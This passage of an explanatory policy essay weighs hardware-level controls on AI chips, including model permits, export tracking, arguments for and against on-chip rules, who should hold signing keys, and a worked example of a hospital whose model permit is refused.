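| FlexHEG | Programmable rules, which could include approved models | Early prototype, full version only proposed |
| Throttling by Ma, Forzani and colleagues | The speed of language-model calculations | Simulated |
| Forzani's switch | Whether, or how fast, a GPU computes | Implemented and verified by its designer |
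| Voting by Chandra and colleagues | One agent's computing budget | Mathematical model |

The US Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 text that would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion within a year of enactment. Periodic inspections could satisfy this requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA's staff told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if tracking is feasible, locating a chip is much easier than recognising the model on it, and the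 bill doesn't require permits for models.

### The case for control

The best argument for putting rules in hardware is that a software gate works for a bank that wants one but doesn't restrain a smuggler who has bought a rack of GPUs. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that export controls have to be very broad to work, which harms American companies and alienates partner countries. Rules on the chip could be more precise. O'Gara and colleagues add that a government would have less reason to forbid sales if it were confident of how buyers use the chips, so manufacturers might gain customers.

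Hardware rules could also make international agreements easier to keep. Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement to limit AI development would be stable if a state that cheated had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning were worth no more than about 1.5 times the present balance of power. A short calculation gives roughly the same boundary. If the present balance is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe 0, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A state that valued winning at 2 would expect 1.35 and have a good reason to cheat. Chips that quickly revealed a violation would help by reducing the cheater's chance of winning.

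Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues are among the strongest defenders of control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that could stop dangerously large training runs worldwide, through offline licensing, limits on total computation, restrictions on where models can run, and a register of chips. They cite an estimate that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds by 2027 or 2028, but accept that the hardware is not ready.

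A permit tied to both the weights and the device would also help against theft. A thief with an exact copy of the laboratory's model couldn't run it on a controlled chip, because the permit would be for another machine. Changing a few weights wouldn't help the thief, because the altered model would have no permit. An authority could also withhold permits from models that failed a safety test.

Most of this case concerns large training runs and a few very capable models, so it doesn't justify requiring permission for every model. Petrie and colleagues describe a narrower option, in which a powerful model trained on controlled chips may leave those chips only in encrypted form, for use on other approved chips. This extends the locks in section 7 from one owner's models to a class of models, and the same chips could still run everything else.

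### The case against

Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* makes the most direct case against such controls. Vipra expects function creep, in which a government introduces a power for one purpose and then uses it for others. Police forces have introduced facial recognition to find missing children and later used it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government that could shut down dangerous AI could also shut down lawful computing by a journalist or a disfavoured company. Buyers would no longer fully own their chips, and new companies would have trouble competing if an established manufacturer or its government could decide what they may train.

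Licensing controls on chips could meet public resistance, as the Clipper chip did in the 1990s. The US National Security Agency developed that chip to give government agencies access to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues attribute its failure to privacy concerns and technical weaknesses. They propose limiting controls to the most dangerous hardware, and note that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. This limit would exempt almost everyone's phone and laptop, but it would still cover a university or hospital that had bought a single data-centre GPU, unless the rules also exempted small installations.

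Permits for specific models would create a new form of surveillance, because the authority would learn from each request which organisation runs which model, and roughly how much. The authority could avoid this by publishing a signed list of approved model hashes for chips to check locally. But withdrawing a model would then take longer, because chips would keep accepting it until their owners installed the updated list.

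Small developers and open-weight models would suffer most from an approved list. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If an authority spent one hour on each, the reviews would take about 1,100 people a full year. A large company could wait for a thorough evaluation and pay for it, but a student who had fine-tuned a model over a weekend probably couldn't. Automatic approval would avoid the delay, but it would mean very little.

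Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people toward unsupervised ones. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get around bans at work, but not that a ban on downloading models would have the same result. The smuggling of at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025 is better evidence that people evade national controls.

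Countries without their own AI chips would also become more dependent on those that have them. Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, so open-weight models are one of the few ways for others to run advanced AI independently. A foreign permit system would remove much of that independence. The researcher Lennart Heim has warned that even allies might refuse to buy chips with a remote off-switch. Vipra expects such controls to encourage other countries to build their own chip industries. The controls would then fail abroad, but governments would keep the new powers they had gained at home.

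Gomes nonetheless supports some rules in hardware. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with an authority. Chips that missed a check would lose some capabilities instead of shutting down. The most capable models would be tied to particular machines. This last rule would restrict how people deploy models, although Gomes says none of the rules would. People couldn't freely download and run a model that works only on registered machines, so the most capable models would no longer be open-weight in Gomes's sense of the term.

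Restricting chips to a list of approved models would also help less than it might seem. Older chips would remain in use for years without any controls, and Petrie and colleagues expect that some groups will always find uncontrolled computing power. A chip also can't determine whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. A compulsory list for all AI chips would therefore burden many harmless users while missing some dangerous ones. Controls on the largest clusters are easier to defend, because those clusters are few and can do the most harm.

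### Who signs the permits

Control of the signing key and control of the approved list are separate powers. A technical office might hold the key and sign whatever a regulator had approved, or a manufacturer might control both. Splitting them between two bodies makes abuse harder, because someone who steals the key still can't change the published list unnoticed, and a corrupt reviewer can't issue secret permits without the key.

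A single key would be a serious risk. In Petrie's design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it in chips already sold. If a thief obtained the matching private key, those chips would accept the thief's permits for as long as they worked. If the authority lost every copy of the private key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends backups in different places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum.

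Suppose five parties each have a 1% chance of having their key stolen, a separate 1% chance of losing it, and no shared risks.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can issue permits | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single key holder | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Three of five | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |

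Requiring three of five signatures makes both accidents about a thousand times less likely than with a single key. The improvement would be smaller if all five parties used the same faulty equipment or a war affected several of them.

A quorum doesn't prevent deliberate refusal, though. Gomes wants several parties to agree before anybody can revoke a permit, but where permits expire, the parties can end them by not renewing them. If renewal requires three signatures, three parties could stop every chip by declining to sign, perhaps over an unrelated trade dispute. Letting any one party renew would solve this, but a thief would then need only one key. Petrie and colleagues propose a better safeguard, a "bill of rights" built into the chip, which would guarantee certain uses even without a licence.

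The table compares four possible key holders.

| | Manufacturer | Chip's owner | One state | Five parties, three signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Quick, but open to commercial motives | Outsiders can't revoke | Quick, but open to political motives | Three refusals stop renewal |
| Appeal | Complaint or contract claim | Not needed | Courts, though foreigners may have little access | A joint tribunal, which the parties would have to create |
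| Emergency exception | Depends on customer support | Immediate | An official on call | Slow, unless one party may sign a short permit alone |
| Audit | Outsiders need access to company records | The owner could hide misuse | Public auditors, but secrecy may limit them | The parties can check one another |
| Manufacturer disappears | Chips stop unless another company takes over the key | Permits continue | Permits continue | Permits continue |

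The owner should hold the key when the purpose is to protect the owner, as with the bank's gate. For an agreement between rival states, joint control is the only option in the table that doesn't require one side to trust the other. Giving the key to the manufacturer would be easiest, because it already makes the chips and issues their updates, but this would leave customers least protected against the manufacturer's commercial interests or bankruptcy.

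Gomes proposes public logs of every permit and refusal, rules that lapse unless legislators renew them, and seats for civil society groups that can challenge decisions before independent reviewers. These safeguards would help under any of the four arrangements. Tamper-evident logs are the easiest to introduce, since Sigstore already runs one for software signatures.

### A hospital's model is refused

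Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an AI laboratory's open-weight model to sort X-rays by urgency. The hospital's chips need a permit that names the model's weights, and a state authority issues permits only for models with an accepted version of the laboratory's watermark. The authority learns that people can now forge the version in the hospital's model, so it stops accepting it. When the hospital's permit expires, the authority refuses to renew it, although neither the model nor the evidence about its safety has changed.

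Refusing the hospital's model follows the rule, but it is probably a mistake. A forgery discovered this year is a good reason to distrust new models with version 2 marks. That reason doesn't apply to the hospital's model if the authority recorded its hash before anyone could forge the mark. The authority could keep renewing permits for those exact weights while refusing new version 2 models. If it doesn't know when forgery became possible, it could review the models it admitted during the doubtful period.

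Without such an exception, the hospital needs a new watermark, like the bank with its archived model in section 2. The laboratory holds the secrets for making one, but the hospital may not want to send it weights that could reveal patient data. The hospital must also retest the newly marked model on X-rays. Suppose all this takes six weeks and each permit lasts up to 30 days. If the authority retires version 2 without notice, the hospital will be without its model for 12 to 42 days. Six weeks' notice would prevent this interruption.

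The authority should tell the hospital whether it suspects the model or only the watermark, so the hospital can decide what to do and whether to appeal. If the problem is the watermark, an appeal officer who didn't write the rule could grant a temporary permit to run the old weights on the hospital's own chips. If there is evidence that the model misses urgent cases, the hospital should stop using it and have its doctors sort the X-rays.

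A power cut would make the problem more urgent. In Petrie's main design, the hospital can't store an emergency permit in advance, because the permit has to match a nonce that the chip generates after it restarts. With the serial numbers that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the hospital could keep a single-use permit in a safe. A stolen permit would work only on the hospital's chip and for a limited amount of computing.

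The hospital might not need a permit under the exemption that Petrie and colleagues propose for small clusters. They argue that restricting small-scale computing is largely futile, because people with bad intentions can almost always find a few uncontrolled chips.
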